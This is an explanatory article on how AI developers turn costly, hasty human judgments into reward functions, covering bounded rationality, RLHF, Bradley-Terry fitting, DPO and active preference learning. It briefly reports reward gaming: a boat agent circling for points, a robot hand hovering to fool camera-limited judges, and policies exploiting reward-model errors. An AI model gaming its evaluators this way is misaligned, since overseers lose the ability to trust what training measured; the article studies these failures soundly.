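# Specifying human preferences for AI training when judgments are costly

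## What is being specified, and why are the judgments costly?

Developers train many AI systems, including chatbots and coding assistants, by scoring their behaviour and adjusting them to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Preference specification means making those scores reflect what people want. This is hard because, for most useful tasks, people can neither state exactly what they want nor judge every output correctly at a glance. Developers therefore have to base the scores on a limited number of judgments, many of them hasty.

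A *policy* is the rule by which a system chooses what to do or say. Formally, it maps everything the system has observed and done so far to a probability for each possible next action. A *reward function* assigns a number to each behaviour or outcome. *Reinforcement learning* is the family of training methods that change the policy by trial and error to increase the total reward. The reward function defines success, and the training algorithm searches for any way to achieve it, including ways nobody intended.

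Games keep score, which gives them a ready-made reward function. Leike, Krueger and colleagues pointed out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) that tasks such as answering emails or running a business have none. The objective exists only in the intentions of the person who wants the work done, and that person may understand it only implicitly.

Designers can still try to write a reward by hand. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) is the standard reference for how this goes wrong. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, the designers wanted the boat to finish the race as fast as possible, but the agent also earned reward for hitting green blocks along the track. DeepMind (2020) explains that this extra reward changed the optimal policy. The boat earned the most reward by going in circles and hitting the same blocks repeatedly, so it lost every race.

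A designer can fix the boat's reward because everyone knows what winning a race means, but nobody has a comparable rule for a helpful answer or a sound piece of software. Automatic scores exist for some open-ended tasks, such as the BLEU score for translation, but Leike and colleagues call them poor proxies that yield degenerate results when a system optimises them directly. The usual solution is to ask a *judge*, meaning the person or AI system whose judgments supply the training signal, and to learn a reward from the judge's answers.

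That move assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues state this assumption openly and give an exception. When the output is only a yes or no, checking it may take as much work as answering the question afresh, though they think that also asking for an explanation usually makes evaluation easier again.

### What a judgment costs

Suppose a reviewer has ten minutes to choose between two code patches, A and B, that claim to fix the same bug. Patch A looks tidier but has a fault that takes two hours to find. The reviewer picks A, and that choice enters the training data as a *comparison*, a judgment of which of two outputs is better. The assumption that judging is easier than doing looks doubtful here, since a competent programmer might well write patch A in less than two hours.

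The most visible reason better judgments cost more is that they take more of the judge's time. One two-hour review takes as long as twelve ten-minute reviews, so a fixed budget buys either many shallow judgments or a few deep ones. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) consider some tradeoff between cost and quality inherent in collecting human feedback. They add that companies often pay evaluators per example, which gives evaluators a reason to cut corners.

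Missing information is a separate difficulty. The reviewer may not know how many people will use the program at once, or which older systems depend on it, and studying the patch for longer will not reveal either. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people gave feedback on a simulated robot hand meant to grasp an object, but saw only flat images of the three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because from that angle the judges could not tell hovering from grasping. A second camera might have shown them the difference, which they could not have found by looking longer at the same images.

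Judging also takes computation, the work of inferring what an option leads to from what the judge can see. A patch, the code around it and the inputs it receives determine what the program will do, so the judge can see everything needed to find the fault in A. Someone still has to trace the execution and think of the case that breaks it. More time is not always enough. Casper and colleagues cite a study of machine-written summaries in which evaluators missed over half of the critical errors despite having unlimited time.

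These costs overlap in practice. A judge in a hurry, for example, will overlook information on the screen. Distinguishing them is useful because different things reduce each one. Money buys more of the judge's time, and better instruments or fuller disclosure supply information. The computation may require tools, a more expert judge, or an assistant that does part of the tracing. Casper and colleagues rate simple mistakes made in haste and gaps in what the judge can see as tractable, meaning that better practice could address them within the existing training method. They rate both the tradeoff between cost and quality and the difficulty of judging hard tasks as fundamental, meaning that a full solution would need something other than that method.

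### Quick and considered judgment

A *quick judgment* is the answer a judge gives with the time and information allowed. A *considered judgment* is the answer the same judge would give with ample time, information and help. In the example, the quick judgment favours A, but the considered judgment favours B if the fault is serious and B is sound.

The reviewer wants software that works and would withdraw the vote for A on seeing the fault, which is a reason to aim training at the considered judgment. But the quick judgment has the large advantage that someone actually gave it and it was recorded, while the considered judgment is usually hypothetical. To pin down the considered judgment, one has to specify how many hours are enough, which documents the judge can read and who helps, and different choices could produce different verdicts. For some outputs, such as jokes, the first reaction is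 what matters, and hours of study would not improve the judgment.

So people must choose the target, because no training algorithm determines it. Leike and colleagues set aside the related questions of whose preferences a system should follow and how to trade off one person's preferences against another's, which they call the "preference payload". The choice between hasty and careful judgments arises even when the system serves only one person.

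### Choosing well with limited thought

*Bounded rationality* is the study of choice by agents with limited time, information and computation. It matters here because people who are short of time use particular shortcuts that affect their choices in detectable ways, so their quick judgments differ from considered ones by more than random error.

The founding text is from 1955. The economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, took aim at "economic man", the figure in economic theory who knows the alternatives, has a stable ranking of outcomes and can calculate which alternative ranks highest. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such calculations in choices of any complexity. He proposed a simpler procedure. The chooser divides outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, looks at alternatives one after another, and takes the first that is satisfactory. His example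 is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable and takes the first offer above it, without waiting to see whether $25,000 would have turned up. This rule later acquired the name *satisficing*. (The phrase "bounded rationality" is not in the paper either; Competition Policy International dates its first appearance to 1957.)

Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. By searching for a clearly good move instead of the best one, he cut the lines he had to examine in two test positions to fewer than 100.

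Satisficing makes it harder to infer preferences from choices. If the reviewer opens patch A first, finds that it passes the tests and reads cleanly, and stops there, then the record "A over B" means only that A was good enough. B might have won if the reviewer had opened it first. In Simon's account, the boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory, or *aspiration level*, rises when good alternatives are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. The same patch could therefore pass after a morning of bad ones and fail after a morning of good ones, even though what the reviewer wants has not changed.

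Simon shows in an appendix that the seller's best acceptance price on a given day equals what the seller can expect to receive by refusing to sell that day and setting the best prices from then on. To compute it, the seller needs practically complete knowledge of the probabilities of all future offers, so deciding how hard to search can take more knowledge than the original decision did.

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a 1995 paper in artificial intelligence, met this difficulty by changing what gets graded. They rate whole programs, where earlier theories had rated single decisions or single bouts of deliberation. Take a machine M, the set L of all programs that M can run, and a set of environments E with a probability for each. Let V(l, M, E) be the expected value of what happens when M runs program l. The *bounded-optimal* program is then

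l* = the program l in L that maximises V(l, M, E).

Some program always meets this standard, because programs are compared only with others that could run on the same machine. The standard of perfect rationality, by contrast, may not be met by any program. For example, a chess program that reliably finds the right move but takes 10⁵⁰ times too long will run out of time and lose.

They prove simple results for simple cases, and two of these apply to the reviewer. Suppose the reviewer can follow one of several procedures, each with a known running time t and a known quality q. Under a fixed deadline, the best procedure is the highest-quality one that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but each minute reduces the value of the result by c, the best procedure is the one with the largest q − ct. The figures below are invented for illustration. Quality is the chance of picking the better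 patch, and picking it is worth 1.

| Procedure | Minutes | Quality | Net value at c = 0.001 | Net value at c = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skim both patches | 2 | 0.55 | 0.548 | 0.540 |
| Read both closely | 9 | 0.65 | 0.641 | 0.605 |
| Trace and test both | 120 | 0.95 | 0.830 | 0.350 |

With a ten-minute deadline, close reading is the best procedure. Without a deadline, the two-hour trace is best as long as the penalty per minute is below about 0.0027, and close reading is best for a wide range of penalties above that. A reviewer who reads closely under the deadline is doing as well as anyone could with those procedures, and still gets this pair of patches wrong. The standard applies to all the patches the reviewer is likely to see, so a good procedure can fail on a particular patch.

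The computer scientist Sanmay Das objects that bounded optimality assumes a set of expected problems, and that it is not obvious how to choose that set. He adds that finding the optimal program is typically intractable even after the set is chosen.

*Resource rationality* carries the idea over to human minds. It is the account on which people make the best use of limited thinking, counting its cost. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, score a mental strategy, or heuristic, by the expected utility of the choice it leads to, minus the expected cost of the thinking. Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2021), in *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, give the score a name and write it in a form close to this:

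RR(h, E, B) = expected u(result) − expected cost(t, ρ)

Here h is the heuristic, E is the environment, and B is the brain that runs the heuristic. The function u is the utility of the result, t is how long the heuristic runs, and ρ is the mental resources it occupies during that time. The cost is an opportunity cost, because attention spent on this patch is unavailable for the next. The resource-rational heuristic is the highest-scoring one the brain can execute. The last two columns of the table show a simple version of this calculation, with minutes as the only resource.

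Experimenters can make the cost of thinking observable. In a task used by Consul, Heindrich and colleagues (2021) in *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning*, participants plan a route across a map of hidden rewards and pay a fee for each location they click to uncover before setting off. The score is the expected reward along the chosen route minus the fee times the expected number of clicks.

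Lieder and Griffiths think evolution and learning have mostly found the good heuristics already, not that people solve the equation in their heads. They present the framework as a method for building models and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, complains that the method at times turns into the claim that people really are resource-rational. The complaint has some force, because Lieder and Griffiths themselves report perceptual experiments in which people gathered more evidence before deciding than the optimal trade-off between speed and accuracy would warrant.

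### Two strategies

Casper and colleagues write the standard model of human feedback as y = f(H, x, ε). A human H, whose desires are described by some reward function, looks at an example x and gives feedback y, with random noise ε. Developers want the reward function but receive the feedback y. The function f includes the effects of the time limit, the missing information and the unfinished computation.

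One strategy is to gather many values of y, train a model to predict them, and use its predictions as the reward. This requires little psychology, and spending more money improves it in a straightforward way, by paying for longer reviews and better tools that bring y closer to considered judgment. If the reviews stay short, the system learns to produce whatever does well in a short review, which in the example is patch A.

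The other strategy is to model the judge's limits and infer the preferences behind the judgments. Griffiths (2019), in *Humans*, a talk on limited cognitive resources, imagines a machine with far more computing power than the people it observes. The machine should not conclude that people have no interest in the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, a famous problem in mathematics, just because they have failed to find them. He compares this to a parent working out what a toddler wants. In the patch example, a reviewer who cares only about correctness, but has ten minutes and knows that tidy code tends to be sound, would choose A. Choosing A is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer values tidiness over correctness, but it would be strong evidence if the reviewer had first spent two hours tracing the code and found the fault.

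In principle, the inference can recover a preference for B that the reviewer never expressed, but only if the modeller has f right, and f includes more than limited computation. After the talk, the political scientist Robert Axelrod objected that people eat too much sugar and fat even when they know it harms them, and Griffiths answered that he did not claim to explain all such behaviour. A modeller who blames every odd choice on lack of time will sometimes explain away a real preference, while one who makes too little allowance for lack of time will wrongly infer that the reviewer prefers tidy code.

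## How does reward modelling turn a few judgments into a reward function?

Most chatbot developers train a function to predict a judge's scores but don't model the judge's limits. They call this function a *reward model*, and they call fitting it and then training a policy against it *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

### From comparisons to a trained policy

Reward modelling starts with a language model, a system that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers usually train it further on answers that people wrote, so that it follows instructions. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, explain that developers do not stop there because good written answers are expensive and qualities such as tone and safety have no single correct answer to copy, whereas people can often say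 which of two answers is better.

Developers give the model a prompt and sample two or more outputs. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models, in which somebody asks who the South African president is. One model answers Jacob Zuma. Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. The judge prefers the second answer, and the dataset gains one record containing the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer.

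Developers often make the reward model from a language model by replacing its final layer with one that outputs a single number. They adjust its parameters until chosen answers tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones. The policy then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. People don't need to judge any answers during this stage. Afterwards, the developers can collect comparisons of the improved policy's answers and repeat the process.

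Fitting the reward model requires an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The usual one is the *Bradley-Terry model*, on which the chance of preferring one option is a logistic function of the difference in reward:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The *loss*, the number that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's actual answer:

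loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model currently scores patch A at 1.2 and patch B at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts that a reviewer will choose A with probability σ(0.8), or 69%. If the reviewer chooses A, the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the reviewer chooses B, the loss is −log 0.31 = 1.17. Either way, training adjusts the scores to make the reviewer's choice more probable, and it adjusts them more when the choice was unexpected. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference has magnitude 0.31 if the reviewer chooses A and 0.69 if the reviewer chooses B.

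These pushes balance when the predicted probability matches the observed frequency. If 69 of every 100 reviewers choose A, the gap settles at 0.8. So the gap measures how consistently reviewers choose A under the conditions they judged in. If they all had ten minutes, asking a thousand more reviewers under the same limit gives a better estimate of what reviewers choose after ten minutes, but no information about what they would choose after two hours.

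Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would fit the same answers equally well, because the formula uses only the difference between them. Developers fix the zero point by convention.

### The penalty for moving away

If the developers trained the policy on the reward model's score alone, it could drift towards outputs unlike any the judges saw, where the score is unreliable, and exploit the errors there. (This is one route to *over-optimisation*.) They therefore subtract a penalty for moving far from the starting model. For an answer y to a prompt x, the policy earns

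r(x, y) − τ log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives the answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives it, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start receives a penalty of 2.3τ. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

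This problem has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives in the form

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Take the two patches again and suppose that the starting model writes each of them half the time. With τ = 1 the best policy writes A 69% of the time, which is the rate at which the reviewers chose it. With τ = 0.2 it writes A 98% of the time. A weak penalty thus turns a two-to-one majority of hasty reviewers into near-certainty.

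Solving the same formula for the reward gives τ log(π*/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two responses to that prompt are compared. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced direct preference optimisation, which substitutes this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

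### Why a few thousand answers can be enough

A reward model reduces the number of judgments needed because it uses what it learns from judged outputs to score others. In the simplest version that Liu and colleagues describe, a language model summarises each prompt and answer as a list of numbers (4,096 for one medium-sized model), and the reward is a weighted sum of that list. The weights are fitted by logistic regression on the differences between chosen and rejected answers. (In practice, developers usually adjust the language model's own parameters as well.) If reviewers keep choosing tidy patches, the weights on the numbers that track tidiness go up. Every tidy patch the policy writes after that scores higher, including the millions that nobody reviews.

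Errors spread the same way, since the comparisons give the regression no reason to put weight on a fault that the reviewers missed.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that reward modelling could work with modern neural networks. Reinforcement learning systems of the time needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far too much for a person to score. Judges instead watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and typically took three to five seconds to say which they preferred. In the best-known result, a simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 of these answers, which the researchers gave themselves in less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* counts this as 900 bits of feedback.

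The larger experiments each took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, and contractors supplied most of the judgments. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 answers produced policies nearly as good as training on the true reward. Seven Atari games took 5,500 answers each, with mixed results. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level when people judged the clips, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. By the paper's estimate, 5,000 answers cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with roughly $25 for computing in the same run. People gave feedback on about 0.1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, according to the proceedings version of Christiano and colleagues.

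The small number of judgments needed depended on several details of the method. The researchers chose which clips to show judges partly by how much the predictions of several reward models differed, though this made results worse on some tasks. They assumed that judges answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted chance of any choice never exceeds 95%. They also collected comparisons throughout training. When they collected them all at the beginning instead, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

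A backflip is also unusually easy to judge quickly. Two seconds of video show nearly everything that matters about it, so a five-second judgment is probably close to the one a person would reach after careful thought. Few useful chatbot answers can be judged that well in so little time.

### Forty labellers and a chatbot

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the pipeline to GPT-3, OpenAI's general-purpose language model, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. The contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts to train the starting model and ranked outputs for about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model. The reinforcement learning stage used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

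For each prompt, a labeller ranked between four and nine outputs. Ranking K outputs yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so one ranking gives between 6 and 36 comparisons. Across 33,000 prompts, that makes between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, but they are far from independent. When the researchers shuffled them together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt together prevented the overfitting.

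Labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, the rate expected if about 84 in 100 chose the more popular output in every pair. A separate group, whose judgments weren't used in training, agreed 77.3% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of labellers they hadn't been trained on with 69.6% accuracy, slightly below the rate at which labellers agreed with each other. These figures are high for the subject. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that its researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time when picking the best of four texts, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with their hired labellers only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another.

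Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they even preferred an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of that GPT-3 model's parameters. This is strong evidence that the method makes a system produce what labellers choose, but weaker evidence that labellers choose well. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* had already warned that when the same pool of people trains and tests a system, success shows that the system fits their judgments well, but not whether those judgments capture what matters. Ouyang and colleagues partly addressed this by testing the models with the separate group of labellers, who also favoured InstructGPT, and by measuring truthfulness.

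### Preference data in 2025 and 2026

In 2026, Liu and colleagues still describe the InstructGPT pipeline as the standard framework, with direct preference optimisation as the most notable alternative. They also list two extensions that reduce the need for human judges. One uses comparisons made by an AI system. The other uses *verifiable rewards*, where an automatic check, such as running a program's tests, supplies the score. Preference data is therefore most useful for tasks where no such check exists.

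The same kind of quick comparison used to train a model can also be used to rank it. On "arena" sites, people compare answers from two models, and a Bradley-Terry model turns their votes into a ranking. The method resembles the Elo ratings of chess players, where a difference in points predicts who will win.

### Choices that are not comparisons

People reveal what they want in many ways besides picking between two outputs. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat them all alike. On their account any piece of feedback is a choice from a set of options C, even if nobody listed the options, and a *grounding function* ψ translates each option into a behaviour that the reward function can score. The probability of choosing option c is

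P(c) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / the sum of exp(β r(ψ(c′))) over all options c′ in C

where β, the *rationality parameter*, says how reliably choices follow reward. With two options and β = 1 this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The other kinds of feedback differ only in C and ψ.

| Feedback | Options the person chose from | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours on show | That behaviour |
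| Demonstration | Every behaviour the person could have shown | That behaviour |
| Correction by pushing a robot | Every push the person could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Switching a robot off | Pressing the button or leaving it alone | Stopping there, or carrying on as planned |

How much a choice reveals depends on the options the person had. Jeon and colleagues consider a robot that has to cross a room with a rug in it. If the person compares two paths that both reach the goal, one over the rug and one around it, the answer is evidence about the rug but not about the goal. A demonstration of the path around the rug is evidence about both, because the person could also have shown paths that ended somewhere else.

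That extra evidence is only as reliable as the learner's assumption about which options the person considered. Suppose a programmer thinks of three possible patches and writes one as a demonstration. If the learner assumes the programmer chose from every patch that would fit in the file, it will infer that the programmer rejected thousands of alternatives that never came to mind. Comparisons avoid this difficulty because the person sees both options.

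### Judging part of a behaviour

Even when judges can see both options, they often see only a fragment of what each would lead to. Christiano and colleagues assumed that judges add up the rewards earned during each clip, a sum called the *partial return*. Their results cast some doubt on this, because labellers in the racing game Enduro seem to have looked ahead. They tended to favour any progress towards passing another car, and the resulting agent did better than one trained on the game's actual score.

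*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) gives a simple case where looking ahead matters. Each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches its goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and another two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the formula predicts that people will be evenly split between them, though few would expect such a split.

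Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by *regret*, meaning how far each action fell short of the best one available:

regret = the sum over steps of [ V*(s) − Q*(s, a) ]

V*(s) is the expected total reward from situation s under the best policy. Q*(s, a) is the expected total reward if the agent first takes action a and then follows the best policy. The two steps towards the goal have zero regret, and the two steps away have positive regret. Regret also doesn't depend on luck, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a bad decision even in a clip where the ticket wins.

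Their mathematical argument against partial return relies on predicted choices depending only on differences in reward. If we add 2 to the reward for every step in the example, each step's reward changes from -1 to 1, and the best policy is never to arrive. But the predicted choice between any two clips of equal length stays the same, so even infinitely many such comparisons could not distinguish the two reward functions. Under the regret model the comparisons would differ, and Knox and colleagues prove that infinitely many of them identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one.

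They also tested the models on 1,812 preferences between clips of a delivery van on a grid, given by fifty people recruited online. The regret model predicted these preferences slightly better than the partial return model, with an average loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62. Random guessing would give 0.69. These losses mean that the models typically gave the subjects' actual answers probabilities of about 57% and 54%, so neither predicts individual choices well. With enough data, both models led to near-optimal policies, but with small datasets the regret model did so more often. The subjects had first learned the rules and payoffs, and the researchers removed those who scored poorly on a test of understanding. Judges who know a task less well may not recognise the best action.

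Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, focus on that weakness. Regret compares an action with what is really best, whereas a judge can only compare it with what the judge believes is best. Their alternative is the *bootstrapped return*:

bootstrapped return = the rewards in the clip + V(the situation at the end of the clip)

V is the reward the judge expects after the clip ends, and that expectation may be wrong. For example, suppose a robot is on the second of seven squares in a row, the treasure is on the last, and each step gives a reward of −1. (The layout is invented to illustrate their idea.) Clip A shows one step left and clip B shows two steps right. A judge who thinks the row ends at a wall expects six more steps after A and three after B, for totals of −7 and −5, and chooses B. A judge who thinks the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the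 right expects only one more step after A, for a total of −2, and chooses A. Both judges want the robot to reach the treasure as soon as possible. If the row does end at a wall, a learner that assumes the judge's regret is accurate would wrongly infer a reward on the left to explain the choice of A.

Marklund and Van Roy tested the idea with two simulated people and a five-by-five grid. Both people wanted the robot to reach the top right corner and stay there. One believed that walls stop the robot, and the other believed that it could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side of the grid. The second person valued all the corners highly, because each seemed close to the goal, and so made different choices about the same clips. Because the learner fitted the reward and the expectations V separately, it recovered the same reward function from both sets of choices.

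Even on a grid of 25 squares, it took roughly 15,000 comparisons to separate goals from beliefs with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when both clips ended on the same square, because the expectations then cancel out. The simulated people chose by exactly the rule that the learner assumed, so the experiment shows that goals and beliefs can be separated if people choose this way, but it gives no evidence that they do.

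The choice among these models makes little difference for most chatbot training, because the judge sees a complete answer and nothing follows it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, and add that, as far as they know, developers have not yet widely trained on preferences over longer exchanges. The choice would matter if a reviewer watched the first twenty minutes of a coding assistant's three-hour session and had to guess how it would end.

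One proposal is to change how people judge clips so that their choices fit the formula. Showing people the computed regret or partial return of each clip brought their choices close to the chosen preference model, but this requires already knowing the reward function. Training people to apply a model also worked well on the task they had trained on. In a follow-up on a new task, training with one of the models had no detectable effect on people's choices, possibly because applying it was too tiring. Rewording the question was the easiest change, but it helped only for some models in some settings.

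## How many judgments are needed, and which are worth asking for?

Whichever model of choice developers use, they have to decide which comparisons to pay for and when to stop. Decision theory has a standard rule for this: ask a question only if the expected improvement in the final decision exceeds the cost of asking. The expected improvement is the question's *value of information*:

value of information = expected value of the best decision after hearing the answer − expected value of the best decision now

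*Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, a 2000 paper by the computer scientists Urszula Chajewska, Daphne Koller and Ronald Parr, applies this idea to questions about what a person wants. Their program starts with a probability distribution over the person's possible utility functions, perhaps learned from similar people. It repeatedly asks the question with the highest value of information, and stops when the expected loss from acting on its current information falls below a set threshold. It therefore needs to learn only the parts of the utility function that could change its recommendation.

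Suppose a team has to merge either patch A or patch B. Merging the better patch is worth 1, and merging the other is worth 0. The team thinks there is a 60% chance that A is better, so merging A immediately is worth 0.6 on average. The table shows how much the team would gain by first paying for one of the three reviews from the earlier example, with the same invented accuracies.

| Review | Minutes | Chance the review is right | Value of information | Net value at 0.001 per minute | Net value at 0.005 per minute |
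|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skim both patches | 2 | 0.55 | 0 | −0.002 | −0.010 |
| Read both closely | 9 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.041 | 0.005 |
| Trace and test both | 120 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.230 | −0.250 |

The skim is worth nothing because it can't change the decision. Even if the skimmer picks B, A still has a 55% chance of being better, so the team merges A either way.

But three independent skims that all favour B would make B the better bet. Buying three skims is worth about 0.012, twice their cost at the lower rate. A program that looks only one question ahead would never buy the first one. Craig Boutilier's *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, from 2002, avoids this by treating the whole interview as one planning problem. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a model of acting when the true state of the world is hidden. Here the hidden state is the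 person's utility function, each question is an action with a cost, and each answer is a noisy observation. A solution specifies what to do after every possible sequence of answers, including when to stop and decide. Solutions are hard to compute because the possible utility functions form a continuum, and most later methods still choose one question at a time.

Reviewers also have to decide how much effort to spend on an answer, so the accuracies in the table depend partly on how the team pays them. In *Costly Valuation Computation in Auctions* (2001), Kate Larson and Tuomas Sandholm studied a similar choice. Their bidders don't know what an item is worth to them and must pay for the computation to find out, so a bidder's strategy includes how much to compute as well as what to bid. Larson and Sandholm showed that bidders may even pay to work out a rival's valuation, including in auctions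 where the rival's bids reveal some of it for free.

### How many answers one comparison takes

Under the Bradley-Terry model, one answer carries information p(1 − p) about the reward difference, where p is the probability that a judge picks the first option. Statisticians call this quantity *Fisher information*. After n independent answers, the standard error of the estimated difference is about

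standard error = 1 / √(n p(1 − p)), so n = 1 / (standard error² × p(1 − p))

Let p be the share of answers that prefer one option in a pair. At an even split, p(1 − p) is 0.25, so estimating the log-odds of p with a standard error of 0.2 takes 1 / (0.04 × 0.25) = 100 answers. At a 90–10 split, p(1 − p) is 0.09, and the same standard error takes 278 answers. If each answer takes ten minutes, that is about 17 hours of judging for the evenly split pair and 46 hours for the other. Even the 17 hours give only modest precision, since the 95% interval for p still runs from about 40% to 60%.

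Lopsided pairs carry less information because judges nearly always give the same answer, which makes it hard to tell a strong preference from a very strong one. But if the developers only need to know which option wins, lopsided pairs need fewer judgments. A majority of five judges identifies the winner of a 90–10 pair 99% of the time. A 52–48 pair needs about 2,500 answers before the expected difference is two standard errors from zero, and at ten minutes per answer that takes more than 400 hours.

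Those 400 hours would rarely be worth spending if only the choice between these two outputs mattered, because picking the slightly worse of two nearly equal options does little harm. Near-ties are worth asking about mainly because a reward model uses the answers to score other outputs. But people usually take longest to choose between options they like about equally, and are least likely to answer consistently when asked about them again.

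### Choosing the next question

In practice nobody asks a hundred people about every pair, because a reward model also learns about each pair from answers about others. Let x be the difference between the features of the two outputs in a pair, meaning the numbers that the model uses to summarise them. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, the information from all the answers so far is a matrix:

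H = the sum over questions of p(1 − p) x xᵀ

The variance of the estimated reward difference for any pair z, including pairs nobody has judged, is then about zᵀH⁻¹z. If the judged patches differ only in tidiness, H contains no information about the weight on correctness, however many answers the developers collect.

*Optimal design* means choosing questions to make this matrix as useful as possible. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of H, which minimises the volume of the region of plausible weights. A G-optimal design minimises the largest variance across the pairs of interest.

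Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that both criteria consider how wide each confidence interval is but ignore where it lies. Suppose the interval for one pair's reward difference runs from 0.5 to 3.5, and the interval for another runs from −0.2 to 0.4. The interval from 0.5 to 3.5 is five times as wide, but it lies entirely above zero, so the winner is already clear. Zhao and Jun propose asking about the pair with the largest *remaining uncertainty*:

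remaining uncertainty = half the width of the interval − the size of the estimated difference

This is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 for the wide interval and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 for the narrow one, so the rule selects the narrow interval. They prove that their rule can greatly reduce the number of answers needed. In one example, there are d unrelated pairs, and all the differences are 1 except for a near-tie with difference ε. A G-optimal method needs a number of answers proportional to d/ε² because it spreads them almost evenly, while their rule needs a number proportional to d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, these expressions come to 10,000 and 200, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

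They tested the rule on an existing dataset of human comparisons of chatbot answers, collected by the AI company Anthropic. The reward was a weighted sum of features from a small language model, which they left unchanged. They revealed the stored labels in batches of 50 and compared methods with equal numbers of labels, so the test measures accuracy for a given number of labels, not how many labels the rule saves. Their rule predicted held-out choices better than five alternatives, including random selection. D-optimal design did well early but then stopped improving. *Uncertainty sampling*, which always picks the pair with the estimated difference closest to zero, started slowly but caught up.

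Uncertainty sampling did far worse on synthetic data with 60 easy pairs and 40 near-ties, which had splits of roughly 51–49 or 52–48. The near-ties all differed in the same direction, so asking mostly about them left the other weights poorly measured. The test used budgets of about 10,000 and 20,000 labels for just 100 pairs.

*Information gain* is another way to choose questions. It measures how much an answer should reduce uncertainty about the reward function:

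information gain = H(answer) − the average of H(answer | reward function) over plausible reward functions

Here H is *entropy*, the uncertainty of an answer in bits, which is 1 for an even chance and 0 for a certainty. Suppose a learner predicts a 50–50 split for two pairs. For the first pair, all the plausible reward functions give A and B equal chances, so the answer is a coin flip whichever function is right, and the information gain is zero. For the second, half the functions give A a 95% chance and half give B a 95% chance. The gain is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits, because the answer helps to show which half is right. Uncertainty sampling can't distinguish the pairs because the overall prediction is the same for both, but information gain is higher for the second.

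Computing information gain requires a sample of plausible reward functions, which is hard to get when the reward model is a neural network with many parameters. Training several networks, as Christiano and colleagues did, provides a sample but takes a lot of computation. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) instead keeps a probability distribution over about 200 numbers that determine the network's parameters, and updates it after each answer. This method ran about five times faster than training five networks.

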